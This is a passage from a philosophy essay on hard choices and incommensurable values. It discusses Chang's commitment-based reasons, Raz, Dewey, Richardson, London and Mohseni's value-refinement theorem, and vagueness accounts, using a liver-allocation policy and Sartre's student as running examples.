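| Apply openly to a smaller newspaper | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Apply for the post without mentioning one poor reference | 8 | 4 | 12 |

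The rule rejects the first option, because no amount of future honesty can add more than 4 points. It allows the third, in which a slight loss of honesty now brings a larger gain later. The 4-point limit works like the cap on the value of saving lives, which can keep a prohibition absolute.

The essay describes how someone can serve a value without trying to maximise it by any means, and why this restraint often serves the value better. Drawing on the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, The Gradient argues that scientists who cared only about spreading as much truth as possible would resort to fraud, bribery and propaganda whenever they expected these to work. Science makes progress because scientists mostly try to influence it by doing good research, which lets other people's judgement correct their own.

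But the scoring rule covers only one value at a time. The essay recognises that practices compete for scarce resources, and says people should divide them carefully, kindly, respectfully, accountably, peacefully, honestly and sensitively. It leaves open how these virtues fit together. An agency that followed this advice would not falsify its waiting list to make access look fairer. But its officials could adopt either policy in all seven ways, so the advice would not help them choose.

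### Creating a reason by committing

Chang's view starts where Hursthouse's two virtuous people part company. Chang (2013), in *Grounding practical normativity*, distinguishes given reasons from will-based reasons. Given reasons do not depend on any act of will. That something would hurt is a given reason to avoid it. An agent creates a will-based reason by willing some consideration to count as a reason. Chang calls her theory hybrid voluntarism because it includes both kinds. In *Hard Choices* she argues that different relations between options call for different responses, which would apply to Sartre's student as follows:

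| How staying compares with leaving | What the student should do |
|---|---|
| Staying is better | Stay |
| They are equally good | Pick one, for instance by tossing a coin |
| They are on a par | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| They are incomparable | Plump for one, a choice that reason does not guide |

As Chang reads Sartre, the student has no reasons either way and can only plump. Chang herself thinks that options in typical hard choices are on a par, so an agent can still respond to them rationally. If she is right about the student's options, he could go through these steps:

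1. He weighs his given reasons, including his mother's need for him, his brother's death and his chances of ever reaching the fighting.
2. He concludes that neither option is better and that they are not equally good. His given reasons have, in Chang's phrase, run out. He cannot be completely sure of this, but he needs only practical certainty, which is enough confidence for what is at stake. A person who is fairly sure of having switched off the kitchen lights need not go back, but the same confidence would not be enough about a baby left in a car.
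3. He puts himself behind a feature of one option, such as his mother's need, and wills it to be a reason for him. Chang compares this to naming a baby. When parents name their son Winston, that makes it his name.
4. His mother's need now gives him a will-based reason as well as a given one. Chang, in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, answers the charge that this counts the same thing twice by pointing out that one apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force. The forces are distinct because their sources are.
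5. He weighs all his reasons again. If the new one is strong enough, he now has most reason to stay.

If he committed himself to the Free French instead, he might have most reason to leave. Chang uses this to explain how reasonable people can disagree about choices like his, since each imagines making a different commitment in his position. He could also drift, perhaps by staying because it was easier, without committing himself to anything. Drifting would not be irrational, but he would miss a chance to shape who he is.

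Given reasons limit what commitment can do. Suppose you can spend a bonus on a new laptop or give it to Oxfam, and your given reasons favour giving. You can will the laptop's extra speed to be a reason, which narrows the gap between the options, but Chang holds that it can never reverse their ranking. She also accepts that commitment has no role where the relevant values can be measured exactly. If the liver agency cared only about the number of lives saved, it would have to adopt policy A. It can choose by commitment only if A and B are on a par when lives and access are considered together.

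### Raz on choosing without a further reason

Joseph Raz also thinks that reasons often leave several options open, but he gives the will a simpler task. Elson's *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* describes two pictures of action that Raz contrasts. On the rationalist picture, people normally do what they believe the strongest reasons support. On the classical picture, which Raz prefers, reasons rule out some options, and the agent simply chooses one of the eligible options that remain. Sartre's student would have good reasons to stay and good reasons to leave, and he could choose either without having most reason for it.

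Chang discusses Raz's example of choosing between a banana, rich in potassium, and a pear, rich in vitamin C. Suppose your reasons do not settle the choice, and you will to have the banana. If willing it merely causes you to take the banana, that does not explain how you could come to have most reason to take it. But if willing it is supposed to give you most reason, the potassium seems to count twice. Chang's rival also cannot say that willing an option always strengthens the case for it. If you must either betray a friend or let a stranger suffer, willing the stranger's suffering may make that option worse.

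Raz can reply that he never set out to explain how the student comes to have most reason. The student needs a justification for what he does, and the reasons for staying provide one as long as leaving is not better. This seems sufficient for a single choice. Chang bases her stronger claim on how people behave when their reasons don't settle a choice. They will happily pick between chicken pie and roast squab for dinner, but someone choosing between careers as a philosopher and a trapeze artist usually keeps deliberating, and this seems rational. She suggests that this person has stopped looking for reasons and is deciding which ones to create.

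Elson offers a less dramatic explanation. Deliberation has benefits and drawbacks, and it can be worth continuing even when one option already looks best. Elson kept comparing travel insurance policies after finding what seemed to be the best one, then bought it and was glad of the reassurance. But it would not be worth weighing two bunches of bananas on a kitchen scale when one is riper and the other bigger, even if the bunches are incommensurable. People may deliberate longer about careers just because more depends on them. This weakens Chang's argument from deliberation, since created reasons are no longer needed to explain the behaviour, but it does not show that people cannot create reasons.

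### How to recognise a wise person

Advice to do what a wise person would do doesn't much help someone who isn't wise. Hursthouse replies that every virtue gives an instruction, such as "do what is honest", and every vice gives a prohibition, such as "do not do what is cruel". Most people can follow these in ordinary cases. But in the liver case, an official might think policy A is more compassionate and policy B is more just, and Hursthouse offers no fixed ranking of the virtues to decide between them.

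People who lack wisdom can also ask for advice, but, like Sartre's student, they then have to choose the adviser. Swartwood (2020) raises a related challenge for psychologists who try to measure wisdom, arguing that they cannot measure its components without an account of what counts as success in wise reasoning. Karlan and Allen (2022), in *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, reply that wisdom is nothing more than its components. They emphasise broad knowledge and skill, along with awareness of one's own limits, and think someone can be wise about tennis without being wise about anything else.

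This reply works best where later events can expose a bad decision. Karlan and Allen begin with a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The employee supervising it had mostly been looking at her phone, and everyone agrees what better supervision should have achieved. The liver agency could check whether its officials were well informed and aware of their limits, and it should not rely on any who weren't. It could also reject a supposedly wise adviser who misjudged easy cases, such as by preferring policy C to policy B. But two officials could pass all these tests and still disagree about A and B, and the results of the policy would not settle their disagreement.

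### Whether commitment is more than picking

A sceptic might ask the student why he committed himself to his mother and not to France. If he cites her need, he is citing something he has already weighed. If he has no answer, his commitment looks like an arbitrary choice. Chang makes the objection harder to dismiss by allowing people to commit to previously irrelevant considerations. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, a person choosing between careers may join the circus because of a cousin's whim, the secret pleasure of wearing sequins or the profits of trapeze rope manufacturers in Korea.

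Chang has to answer that nothing settles which commitment the student should make, and that this leaves him free. She contrasts this freedom with a common picture of rational agency that she rejects, which she calls the Passivist View in *Three Dogmas of Normativity*. *Hard Choices* describes the standard conception, on which agents only discover reasons and respond to them. Her answer makes commitment arbitrary in the sense that prior reasons do not determine it. But a student who commits himself to his mother acquires a reason that can guide smaller decisions, such as whether to take a job near home, whereas a coin toss gives him no reason to care more about her.

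A more worrying form of the objection is that people could license themselves to do anything. A Mafioso might will the death of his enemies and so create a reason to kill them. Chang concedes that he might then have a reason, but thinks it takes little to have one. His given reasons forbid the killing, so he could never have most reason to carry it out. Elson accepts that this reply answers the murder example, but points out that it does not reassure anyone who doubts that willing alone can create reasons. A promise creates a reason by changing the facts, since somebody has now promised, while a commitment is supposed to create one directly.

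Chang's best evidence comes from personal relationships. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Harry is $50 short of the price of a Broadway ticket. You have no general reason to pay for strangers to go to the theatre, but you may have a reason to pay for Harry if he is your friend or lover. Chang argues that the commitment itself creates the special reasons in committed relationships, rather than triggering a prior rule as a promise does. The example is suggestive, but a shared history and the expectations that go with it might explain much of the reason to help Harry. Elson describes another possibility, in which reasons depend on desires and people can change their reasons indirectly by working on their desires. For example, someone might reflect on industrial farming in order to want vegan food more.

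Even if commitments do create reasons, agents may not know which commitments they have made. Chang imagines Jane, who believes that she should be a painter although she is actually committed to a career in banking. Sartre similarly doubted whether his student could know his own feelings. If people can be wrong about their commitments, they cannot always rely on them when deciding what to do.

Commitments may not last, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can ensure that an agent sticks to a choice if the same choice comes up again. But *Hard Choices* allows a person to undo a commitment even a moment after making it. If the student commits himself to his mother, changes his mind at the Spanish border and changes it again in England, he may end up helping nobody. A consequence of the commitment, such as a promise to his mother, may be what keeps him at home, because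 it gives him a further reason that he cannot simply will away.

### Answering to the people who lose

Both views suit a person's decisions about how to live more than they suit a public agency's decisions. Suppose the liver agency adopts policy A. A patient in the worst-served region asks why, and an official replies that a wise person would see that the four lives matter more. The patient has no way to check this. The official could instead reply that the agency has committed itself to saving lives, but the patient has made no such commitment. Chang describes commitments as activities of the individual will that nobody else has to recognise, so one person's commitment may not give anyone else a reason to accept the result.

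Defenders of practical wisdom can point to judges, who also have to decide cases that rules do not settle. Judges publish their reasons, follow precedents where they can and face appeals. An agency could also publish what its officials noticed, which objections they considered and why they found them weaker. This would expose careless or biased judgements, but it would not satisfy a patient who read the reasons and still thought that access mattered more.

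An agency can also publicly make something like a commitment. A health service might declare that it stands for equal treatment wherever people live, and patients could then hold it to that in later decisions. The agency would have to be more restrained than an individual, who may join the circus to please a cousin. It may not adopt policy A because it wants to stand behind the profits of an ambulance company. It also could not drop its commitment whenever its director felt differently, because patients and hospitals need to plan.

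The patient could still object that the agency might equally have committed to the other policy. If A and B are on a par, the agency can admit this and add that adopting B would have given other patients the same complaint. Nobody could then offer a stronger justification for either policy, though the agency could choose by a procedure in which patients from every region took part. But it must first establish that the policies are on a par, and *Hard Choices* requires more confidence when the stakes are higher. With four lives a year at stake, it would not be enough for the officials to say they found the comparison difficult.

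## Revising the options and the values

The agency could check that it has described the two policies and its own aims precisely enough to compare the policies before it decides whether they are on a par. Some philosophers treat a deep value conflict as a reason to do this before choosing. They think such conflicts often come from coarse options or vague aims, and that people can improve both by thinking and by trying things out.

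### Dewey on testing ends

John Dewey thought people should treat their value judgements as hypotheses and test them by acting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* sums up such a hypothesis as "try it, you'll like it". For example, someone who loves ice cream but cannot digest lactose may judge that a lactose-free kind would suit her better than taking pills or giving up ice cream. She can test that judgement by trying some.

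Dewey argued that people cannot properly judge an end until they know what reaching it involves. This was his reply to the objection that she has tested only a means, because she already wanted a dessert that would not make her ill. Suppose a walker heading for a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would bridge it is very narrow at one end, her balance is poor, and a hungry-looking bear stands on the other side. After considering what crossing would involve, she sensibly gives up on reaching the lake.

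A sceptic could say that the walker always cared more about her safety and merely applied a fixed priority to new facts. Dewey's example of a man buying a suit is harder to explain this way. The man usually cares more about price and durability than style, but he needs this suit for interviews that could lead to a much better-paid job. His usual priorities may not fit this purchase, so he has to decide afresh how much style matters, and he may come to value it more. Dewey concluded that people assign weights to values while they deliberate. He accepted that deliberation must take something for granted and eventually reaches "the brute act of holding something dear", but people can question that value too on another occasion.

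If Dewey is right, the liver agency does not need a trade-off rate before it looks closely at its policies. It could adopt policy B for a year and see how people regard the results. The agency could not judge which policy was better from the figures alone, but patients and doctors might change their minds after living under one of them. People in the best-served region might accept a lower chance of a transplant once they knew that patients elsewhere had gained. But this kind of test is seriously biased, because patients who die under a policy cannot say what they think of it. Some choices also allow no second trial. If Sartre's student went to England and then learned that his absence had harmed his mother, he could not undo the harm.

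### Richardson on final ends

A person whose ends change may have learned something, or may have changed without learning anything. In *Ends in deliberation*, a chapter of *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, Richardson (1994) argues that people can deliberate about ends as well as means. The book tries to show how they can do so rationally, even about final ends, those pursued for their own sake.

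Richardson's main tool is specification, which he had earlier applied to duties. To specify an end is to narrow it, which a person can do without contradicting herself because the ends people start with need not be strict rules about every possible act. Someone who wants to help the sick may decide that, for her, this means treating poor patients in her home town. The chapter *Specifying ends* distinguishes specification from deducing a verdict from a rule and from finding the means to an end. She has not deduced her decision from her original aim, and treating those patients is one way of helping the sick, not a means to it. Deliberation sometimes replaces an end altogether. *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, Garver's review of Richardson's book, describes someone who sets out to become a doctor and finds that law school looks better the more she learns about medicine.

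According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, Henry Sidgwick held that people can rationally resolve a conflict between two considerations only by appealing to a third that is more general and more certain. If so, they need a single supreme principle to settle every conflict. Richardson replies that the most general principles are often not the most certain. The liver agency's officials, for instance, can be surer that they should not equalise access by ending transplants than they are of any theory of fairness. They can use that concrete judgement to correct a general aim, changing "narrow the gap" to "improve the chances of patients in the worst-served region".

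In *Practical coherence*, Richardson argues that such revisions gain support from a person's other commitments. His dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, proposes specifying an end so that it fits best with all one's other ends. Sartre's student, for example, could interpret "fight for France" as joining the army in England or as carrying messages for the resistance near home. The second interpretation also lets him look after his mother, which gives him a reason to prefer it beyond simply liking it more. But the Germans might still arrest him, which would leave her on her own.

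Fit is less helpful when several specifications fit equally well. The liver agency could specify fairness as equal chances in every region, which favours policy B, or as a 50% minimum everywhere, which lets it adopt policy A. Either might fit its other aims. Richardson holds that the person deliberating, not an ultimate principle, decides when the argument is over. That is plausible for someone planning her own life, but the agency's officials may want to end the argument at different points. Richardson thinks people's commitments are often open enough to allow a principled compromise, but these officials' commitments might not be.

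Garver also points out that people can have practical reasons not to reconsider an end. If they accept it because of an argument, a better argument may later overturn it. Patients who rely on the agency's commitment to equal access might well prefer that the agency not reconsider it every year.

### The arborist and the baker

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) use decision theory to show when an agent should expect to benefit from this kind of rethinking. They begin with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange in the wild and both want it. As the two see it, they can either divide the orange or fight over it and risk getting nothing, and any gain for one is a loss for the other. Then they reflect and talk. The arborist mainly wants the seeds, to grow more of the trees, and the baker mainly wants the rind for pastries. If the arborist takes the seeds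 and the baker takes the rind, both do better than if they had split the orange in half. If those parts are all they care about, each gets everything they want.

The two people in this story keep their basic aims, but they describe those aims more exactly and discover that "divide the orange" covered several different options. London and Mohseni say they are modelling people who make their existing commitments more precise, not people whose preferences are transformed by an experience. Their theory is therefore closer to Richardson's specification than to Dewey's example of a man who comes to care more about style.

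The model builds on a version of decision theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which treats acts, events and outcomes as propositions. Each proposition has a probability and a value, and can be divided into narrower ones. To refine an act X, the agent replaces it on her list of options with two narrower acts, X₁ and X₂, which between them cover every way of doing X. The arborist could replace "divide the orange" with "divide it and give the baker the rind" and "divide it and keep the rind". She can then refine those acts too. The model can also include new ideas, as refinements of a catch-all option such as "do something I haven't thought of yet".

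The agent does not know which distinctions she will find or how much they will matter, but she can assign probabilities to the possible results. London and Mohseni require these probabilities to satisfy a reflection principle, under which the value she gives X now must equal the average value she expects to give it after refining it. If she expects to value X more after reflection, she should raise her valuation now.

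### Why the expected maximum exceeds the average

Suppose the arborist values dividing the orange at 5. She thinks there is an even chance that the distinction she finds will make no difference, so that both versions are worth 5, and an even chance that one will be worth 8 and the other 2. If she did not distinguish the versions, she would be equally likely to end up with either, so the average is 5 in both cases, as the reflection principle requires. But if she can tell them apart, she can choose the better one. She then has an even chance of getting 8 or 5, so refining raises her expected value from 5 to 6.5.

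For the general proof, let u₁ and u₂ be the values of the two versions. Let *q*, strictly between 0 and 1, be the probability that she would do the first version if she did X without distinguishing the two. E stands for the average over everything she might discover.

1. max(u₁, u₂) ≥ *q*u₁ + (1 − *q*)u₂, and the two sides are equal only if u₁ = u₂.
2. So if she thinks the values might differ, E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[*q*u₁ + (1 − *q*)u₂] = the value she now gives X.

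So if X was already her best option, she expects to do better by refining it before acting, provided that refining itself loses her no utility. This is a counterpart to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that, under broad conditions, evidence about the world cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility if gathering it loses her none. London and Mohseni conclude that rational choice has two stages, "refine, then maximize".

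The proof is valid, but it applies only to distinctions that the agent can act on. If the agency learns that policy B saves more lives in mild winters than in cold ones, it can't act on that distinction because it doesn't control the weather. The theorem also treats the agent's later valuations as correct. Suppose both versions are really worth 5 to the arborist, but she scores one at 6 and the other at 4. Their average is still 5, so the reflection principle can hold. By her own scores she gains a point by choosing the first, but she actually gains nothing.

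When refining has a cost, the agent must compare it with the expected gain. The arborist's expected gain is 1.5, so she should refine if the cost is 1 but not if it is 2. London and Mohseni also consider a series of refinements with the same cost but smaller and smaller expected gains. The agent should keep refining until the next expected gain is less than the cost.

This theorem does not apply directly to a deep value conflict, because it requires each option to have a single overall value. The agency cannot say which of A and B has the higher value, so it cannot start by refining the better one.

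### An option that is best on every value

Isaac Levi gave a rule for acting while the weights of one's values remain uncertain. London and Mohseni's later, separate result for agents with several values concerns whether refinement could make those weights unnecessary. Suppose one option is better on one value and another is better on a second. Refining an option may reveal a version that is at least as good as every alternative on both values and better on at least one. The agent can then choose that version whatever the correct weights are.

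In the liver case, this requires relaxing the assumption that the agency knows exactly what policy B would achieve. Suppose policy B only requires hospitals to share livers between regions, and its figures of 96 lives and a 4-point gap are averages for two methods of transporting livers that the agency thinks it is equally likely to use. When the agency studies the policy more closely, it considers the two methods separately.

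| Option | Lives saved a year | Gap in access |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 12 points |
| Policy B, with transport by road | 91 | 5 points |
| Policy B, with transport by air | 101 | 3 points |

Transport by air saves one more life than policy A and leaves a gap nine points smaller. At a trade-off rate of *r* lives per point, its advantage over A is 1 + 9*r*, which is positive even if *r* is zero. Officials who disagree about *r* can all support it, as can those who put lives first and those who put access first.

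According to the theorem, the agent has some chance of finding such an option if her probabilities cover a whole region of possible results in which one version is best on every value. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion. London and Mohseni call it mild, because it fails only if the agent is certain that no such option exists. That seems fair, but the chance could still be one in a million. An agency that had already commissioned five studies without finding a better version of either policy might reasonably give up.

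Even a successful search may not end the conflict permanently, because the agency can refine policy A too. If it found a version of A that saved 106 lives with a 12-point gap, it would have to weigh five lives against nine points. Searching eliminates poor versions of each policy, but the best versions can still conflict. The liver rules that Bertsimas and colleagues simulated also left policymakers with a choice.

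London and Mohseni acknowledge that refinement bypasses uncertainty about weights without resolving it. Van Amerongen made a similar complaint about Whitbeck's cheap road signs. The complaint matters to someone who wants a theory of how values compare, but much less to an agency that has found a policy everyone can support.

Their argument also extends to people with opposed interests. If both parties think that some version of an act might suit them both, they can expect a better joint result even when only one of them refines an act. This does not apply to games such as chess, whose rules make one player's win the other's loss. Regions competing for livers may be more like the arborist and the baker. One region might care most about transplants for children, and another about how far its patients have to travel.

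### When time is short or the options are fixed

Refining a policy takes time, during which patients die. Suppose the agency's current policy saves 90 lives a year and leaves a 15-point gap. For each month of further study, the agency then saves half a life fewer than if it had adopted policy B at once, and nearly one life fewer than if it had adopted policy A. If the study might only narrow the gap, then to decide how long to continue, the agency must know how many lives a narrower gap is worth, even though the study is meant to avoid the need for such a trade-off rate.

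The agency can reduce the losses from delay by adopting either A or B provisionally while it continues to study them, since both are better than the current policy on both values. This fits Dewey's view that people should hold their judgements provisionally. But it works only if the agency can change policies later without much disruption.

In other cases there may be no further option to find. Dewey's *Conscience and Compulsion* (1917) discussed the "serious moral strain" that many young people had suffered since the United States declared war and entered the First World War. Randolph Bourne's *Conscience and Intelligence in War* (1917) asked how a conscientious objector could follow what Bourne took to be Dewey's advice and attach his conscience to "intelligent alternatives". Bourne thought that people treated any opposition as disloyalty, and that everything the authorities permitted contributed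 to the war. "One resists or one obeys," he wrote. A government can create a further option, such as civilian work, but an objector cannot create it alone, and he might refuse it because it would free somebody else to fight.

People still have reason to look for alternatives despite Bourne's objection, because they often cannot tell whether their options are fixed until they have looked. Suppose an adult and a child will both die without a transplant, and only one liver is available. This looks like a forced choice between two lives, but surgeons can sometimes divide a liver and save both. They cannot divide a heart, but if two patients seem to need the same one tonight, the doctors may discover that one of them can safely wait. If neither can wait and the doctors already know everything relevant, refining the options further will not help them choose.

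### What makes a revision an improvement

Revising values carries a different risk, because the agency might end the conflict by lowering its standards. It could declare a 12-point gap fair and then adopt policy A with a clear conscience. The reflection principle does not prevent this, because it governs only what an agent expects before refining. The agency needs a way to tell learning from rationalisation.

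Pragmatists answer that a revision is an improvement if it solves the problem that prompted it better than the other solutions people have imagined or tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this standard to Dewey, who thought that moral progress consists in acquiring the habit of revising value judgements in response to their widest consequences for everyone. On this account, people can make progress without approaching a fixed ideal. LaFollette, in *Pragmatic Ethics*, similarly regards moral criteria as replaceable tools for directing attention to the relevant features of an act. Calling a 12-point gap fair would fail Dewey's test, because patients in the worst-served region would still have a much lower chance of a transplant and would still have reason to complain.

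The test works well for some changes in medical ethics. Percival's rule about withholding a dangerous truth could protect patients from a shock, but it also prevented them from putting their affairs in order. A doctor can instead ask patients how much they want to know. This avoids much of the harm of both always telling them and never telling them, so people can recognise it as progress without first agreeing on how to weigh honesty against kindness.

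But people can also disagree about what the problem was. Suppose the agency replaces policy A with the original policy B. An official concerned mainly about deaths would say things had got worse, while one concerned mainly about access would say the agency had solved most of the problem. Dewey partly allowed for this. He thought people should revise their description of a problem when their solutions fail, as a doctor reconsiders a diagnosis after an unsuccessful treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people can learn about values from experience only if they remain open about what it means for something to work. Officials who are open in this way can learn from the results and still have different ideas of success.

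A pragmatist can reply that nobody has a standard of success independent of everything people already value, and that people often agree well enough without one. If the agency adopts policy B with air transport, fewer patients die than under policy A and access is more equal, so both officials can call it progress. If the agency can reduce one complaint only by making another worse, the officials have to weigh the two complaints against each other to judge whether it has made progress.

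## Whether gaps in the ranking are real and whether they block choice

Officials who try to weigh the two complaints may be looking for an answer that does not exist. If the ranking of policies A and B has a gap, further study will not fill it. The ranking may instead be vague, or it may be complete but unknown. Philosophers disagree about which description fits hard choices and about how much it matters, since an agent may be able to choose well without ranking every pair of options.

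Suppose the liver agency's officials agree that the trade-off rate *w*, the number of lives that closing the gap in access by one point is worth, is between 0.3 and 0.8, but they don't agree on an exact figure. Policy A saves 100 lives with a 12-point gap, and policy B saves 96 lives with a 4-point gap, so A is better than B if *w* is below 0.5. Policy A+ saves one more life than A with the same gap, so it is better than B if *w* is below 0.625.

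### An answer that nobody knows

Regan held that, of any two items, either one is better or they are equally good. On this view, as Chang explains, one of these relations holds even between options that seem incomparable, but we sometimes find it hard to know which.

Suppose the true rate is 0.55. B is then better than A by 0.4 lives, and A+ is better than B by 0.6. An official who knows only the agreed range cannot tell whether A or B is better, or whether A+ or B is better. She hesitates over both pairs, just as people do in the small improvement argument, although the ranking has no gap. That argument starts from the premise that A is neither better nor worse than B, but she can say only that she doesn't know whether A is better or worse.

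Wang objects that Sartre's student would still face a hard choice if he could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. But even then, he might not know how much each consequence mattered. A more serious problem is that nothing seems to make 0.55 the correct rate and 0.56 a mistake. Nobody can describe a measurement that would reveal *w* in the way a thermometer reveals a patient's temperature. Someone who believes in a hidden rate can coherently answer that some truths are beyond our reach, but that answer gives the rest of us no reason to think the rate exists.

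If the difficulty is only ignorance, the original argument survives on its weak reading alone, because a correct weighting exists.

### Whether the word "better" leaves room for gaps

Another argument for a complete ranking comes from the logic of language. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) defend Comparability, the principle that if we can assess two things for some quality, then one has at least as much of it as the other. They think this principle belongs to the logic of comparative words, as transitivity does. We can see that transitivity holds even for an invented word whose meaning we don't know. If John is "glofer" than Mary, and Mary is glofer than Fred, then John is glofer than Fred.

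Their simplest evidence is an inference that hardly anyone would question: "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's. So Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's." If two papers could be incomparable, the first sentence might be true and the second false.

A more elaborate argument relies on a principle they call Strong Monotonicity, under which anything good is better than anything that is not good. Applied to the liver case, it runs as follows:

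1. Take a series of versions of policy A with the same 12-point gap, each saving one life fewer than the last. The top ones are good policies and the bottom ones are not, so at some point a good version comes just before one that is not good.
2. Anyone who believes in gaps should expect some version of policy B to be incommensurable with both of these neighbours, as B seems to be with A+ and A.
3. That version of B is either good or not good.
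4. If it is good, it is better than the lower neighbour. If it is not good, the higher neighbour is better than it.
5. So it cannot be incommensurable with both.

Someone who believes in gaps could accept that none of them crosses the line between good policies and the rest. But the same problem arises at the lines between good and very good, and between very good and extremely good. Every gap would have to fit between these lines, and it is hard to see why weighing lives against access should become easy at exactly those points.

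*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and maintains that incomparability is possible. One way to resist these arguments is to deny the principle near the boundary between good and not good. Perhaps one policy only just counts as good, because of the lives it saves, and another only just fails to, because of how it treats the regions, yet the first is not better overall. Dorr and colleagues find it obvious that a good career is better than one that isn't good. They are surely right about clear cases, but the argument needs the principle to hold at the boundary too.

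Their conclusion also covers only ordinary comparatives, since they set aside stipulated ones such as the logician's use of "stronger" for a theory that entails another. An agency could likewise stipulate that one policy is superior to another if it scores higher at every rate from 0.3 to 0.8. That relation has gaps by definition. The agency would then need grounds other than grammar to decide whether this relation or ordinary betterness should guide its choice.

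We can know that two policies are comparable without knowing which is better, and Dorr and colleagues think the answer is often vague. They compare the claim that neither of two comedians is funnier, and that they are not equally funny either, with the remark that someone "is not bald, but he is also not not bald". In both cases, they suggest, "not" means something like "not definitely". They also note that philosophers who present such examples tend to hedge. Parfit, for instance, writes only that we "might claim" that neither of two things is better.

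### Vagueness and the collapsing principle

Suppose we keep policy B's 4-point gap but vary the number of lives it saves. A version that saves 98 or more is better than A at every rate in the officials' range, and one that saves 93 or fewer is worse at every rate. For versions that save 94 to 97, the ranking depends on the rate. The philosopher John Broome examines series like this one in *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997). His simplest example compares a reddish-purple patch with a band of colour that runs from red through orange to yellow. The red end of the band is redder than the patch and the yellow end is less red, but somewhere in the middle there is no determinate answer to whether the band is redder than the patch.

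In the later chapter *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome distinguishes two kinds of incommensurateness that might occur in the middle. If it is soft, it is vague which item is redder or which policy is better, whereas if it is hard, it is definite that neither is better and that they are not equally good. On the soft account, we can treat each rate from 0.3 to 0.8 as one way of making "better" precise, and count a statement as definitely true only if it is true at every such rate. It is then definitely true that either A is better, B is better or they are equally good, but none of the three is definitely true on its own.

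Broome's best-known argument against hard gaps uses what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. He defends it with an example from Canberra, where suburbs are named after great Australians. Suppose a new suburb must be named after the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have one, and the two candidates are Exe and Wye. The claim that Wye is the greater of the two is false, but the same claim about Exe is not. The suburb should plainly be named after Exe, and Broome thinks this would not be plain unless Exe were greater.

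If the versions of B that save 95 and 96 lives fall in a hard gap, the gap presumably has blurred edges. For the version that saves 97, it may then be definite that A is not better, but indefinite whether this version is better than A. The principle implies that this version is better, so the gap must have exact limits. Since "better" is obviously vague, Broome concludes that there are no hard gaps.

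The Canberra example does not establish the collapsing principle, because we may have good reason to prefer a candidate who might be greater to one who definitely isn't. In one counterexample, Elson imagines someone who prefers any large country to any that isn't large for a holiday, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and it is indefinite whether France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better, but that could be true only if France were definitely large. Broome now accepts that this shows the principle is not universally true, though he calls the example highly contrived and thinks the principle may hold in common cases.

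Dorr and colleagues give a less contrived counterexample. Sculptors are soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is indefinite whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the same reasoning, it implies that the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. Only some of the crown would then be part of the statue, which is certainly false.

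Broome's other argument is that comparisons in the middle zone seem to come in degrees. A version of B that saves 97 lives has a stronger claim to be better than A than one that saves 94. Vagueness explains this easily, since the first beats A at any rate above 0.375 and the second only above 0.75. In a hard gap, both versions are definitely not better than A, and nothing yet distinguishes them. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive. Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz explain degrees without vagueness by considering all the orderings of the options that a reasonable person may adopt. They count one option as nearly better than another if nearly all of these orderings favour it. A real gap can then have degrees, so this argument does not decide the matter either.

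The vagueness account does not depend on either argument. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends it without the collapsing principle, arguing that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of hard choices. We already know that evaluative words are vague, so this explanation doesn't require us to posit anything new. It doesn't follow that vagueness explains every apparent gap. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, describes a model of value that allows for both incommensurability and vagueness.

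Chang's main objection, as described in a review of the 2022 collection *Value Incommensurability*, is that arbitrary stipulation can resolve vagueness but leaves something unresolved in at least some hard choices. Nobody asks whether a barber got it right when he decides that "bald" means having fewer than 10,000 hairs, but if the agency sets *w* at 0.55 by tossing coins, patients will still want to know whether that is what access is worth.

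The two examples do differ in this way, but the stakes might explain why. "Dead" and "adult" are vague too, and people argue fiercely about where the law should draw those lines. Dorr and colleagues make a related point about "good career", which is also vague. A disagreement about where good careers begin seems just as substantial as one about how a career in music compares with one in law.

### Chang's chaining argument

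Chang thinks there is a gap between "better", "worse" and "equally good", and that the relation of being on a par fills it. To support this she has to show that options like A and B are comparable at all. Her chaining argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, starts from Mozart and Michelangelo:

1. Neither artist was more creative than the other, and they were not equally creative.
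2. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a sculptor who is clearly less creative than Mozart.
3. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, because he is better.
4. Between two very different items, a small change in one respect cannot turn comparability into incomparability.
5. So Mozart is comparable with the next sculptor up, and with the one after that, all the way to Michelangelo.
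6. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, some fourth relation does.

The agency could build the same kind of chain from policy A down to a version that saves only 60 lives, which is clearly worse than B.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument resembles the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy it, but someone who keeps taking grains ends up without a heap. Elson argues that this resemblance explains why the fourth step is so plausible. A parallel case suggests he is right to be suspicious. If A is not worse than B, then somewhere between 60 lives and 100, one extra life must turn a policy that is worse than B into one that is not, even though it seems just as plausible that one life could never do this. Chang needs a reason to trust the principle about comparability when the matching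 principle about "worse" is false.

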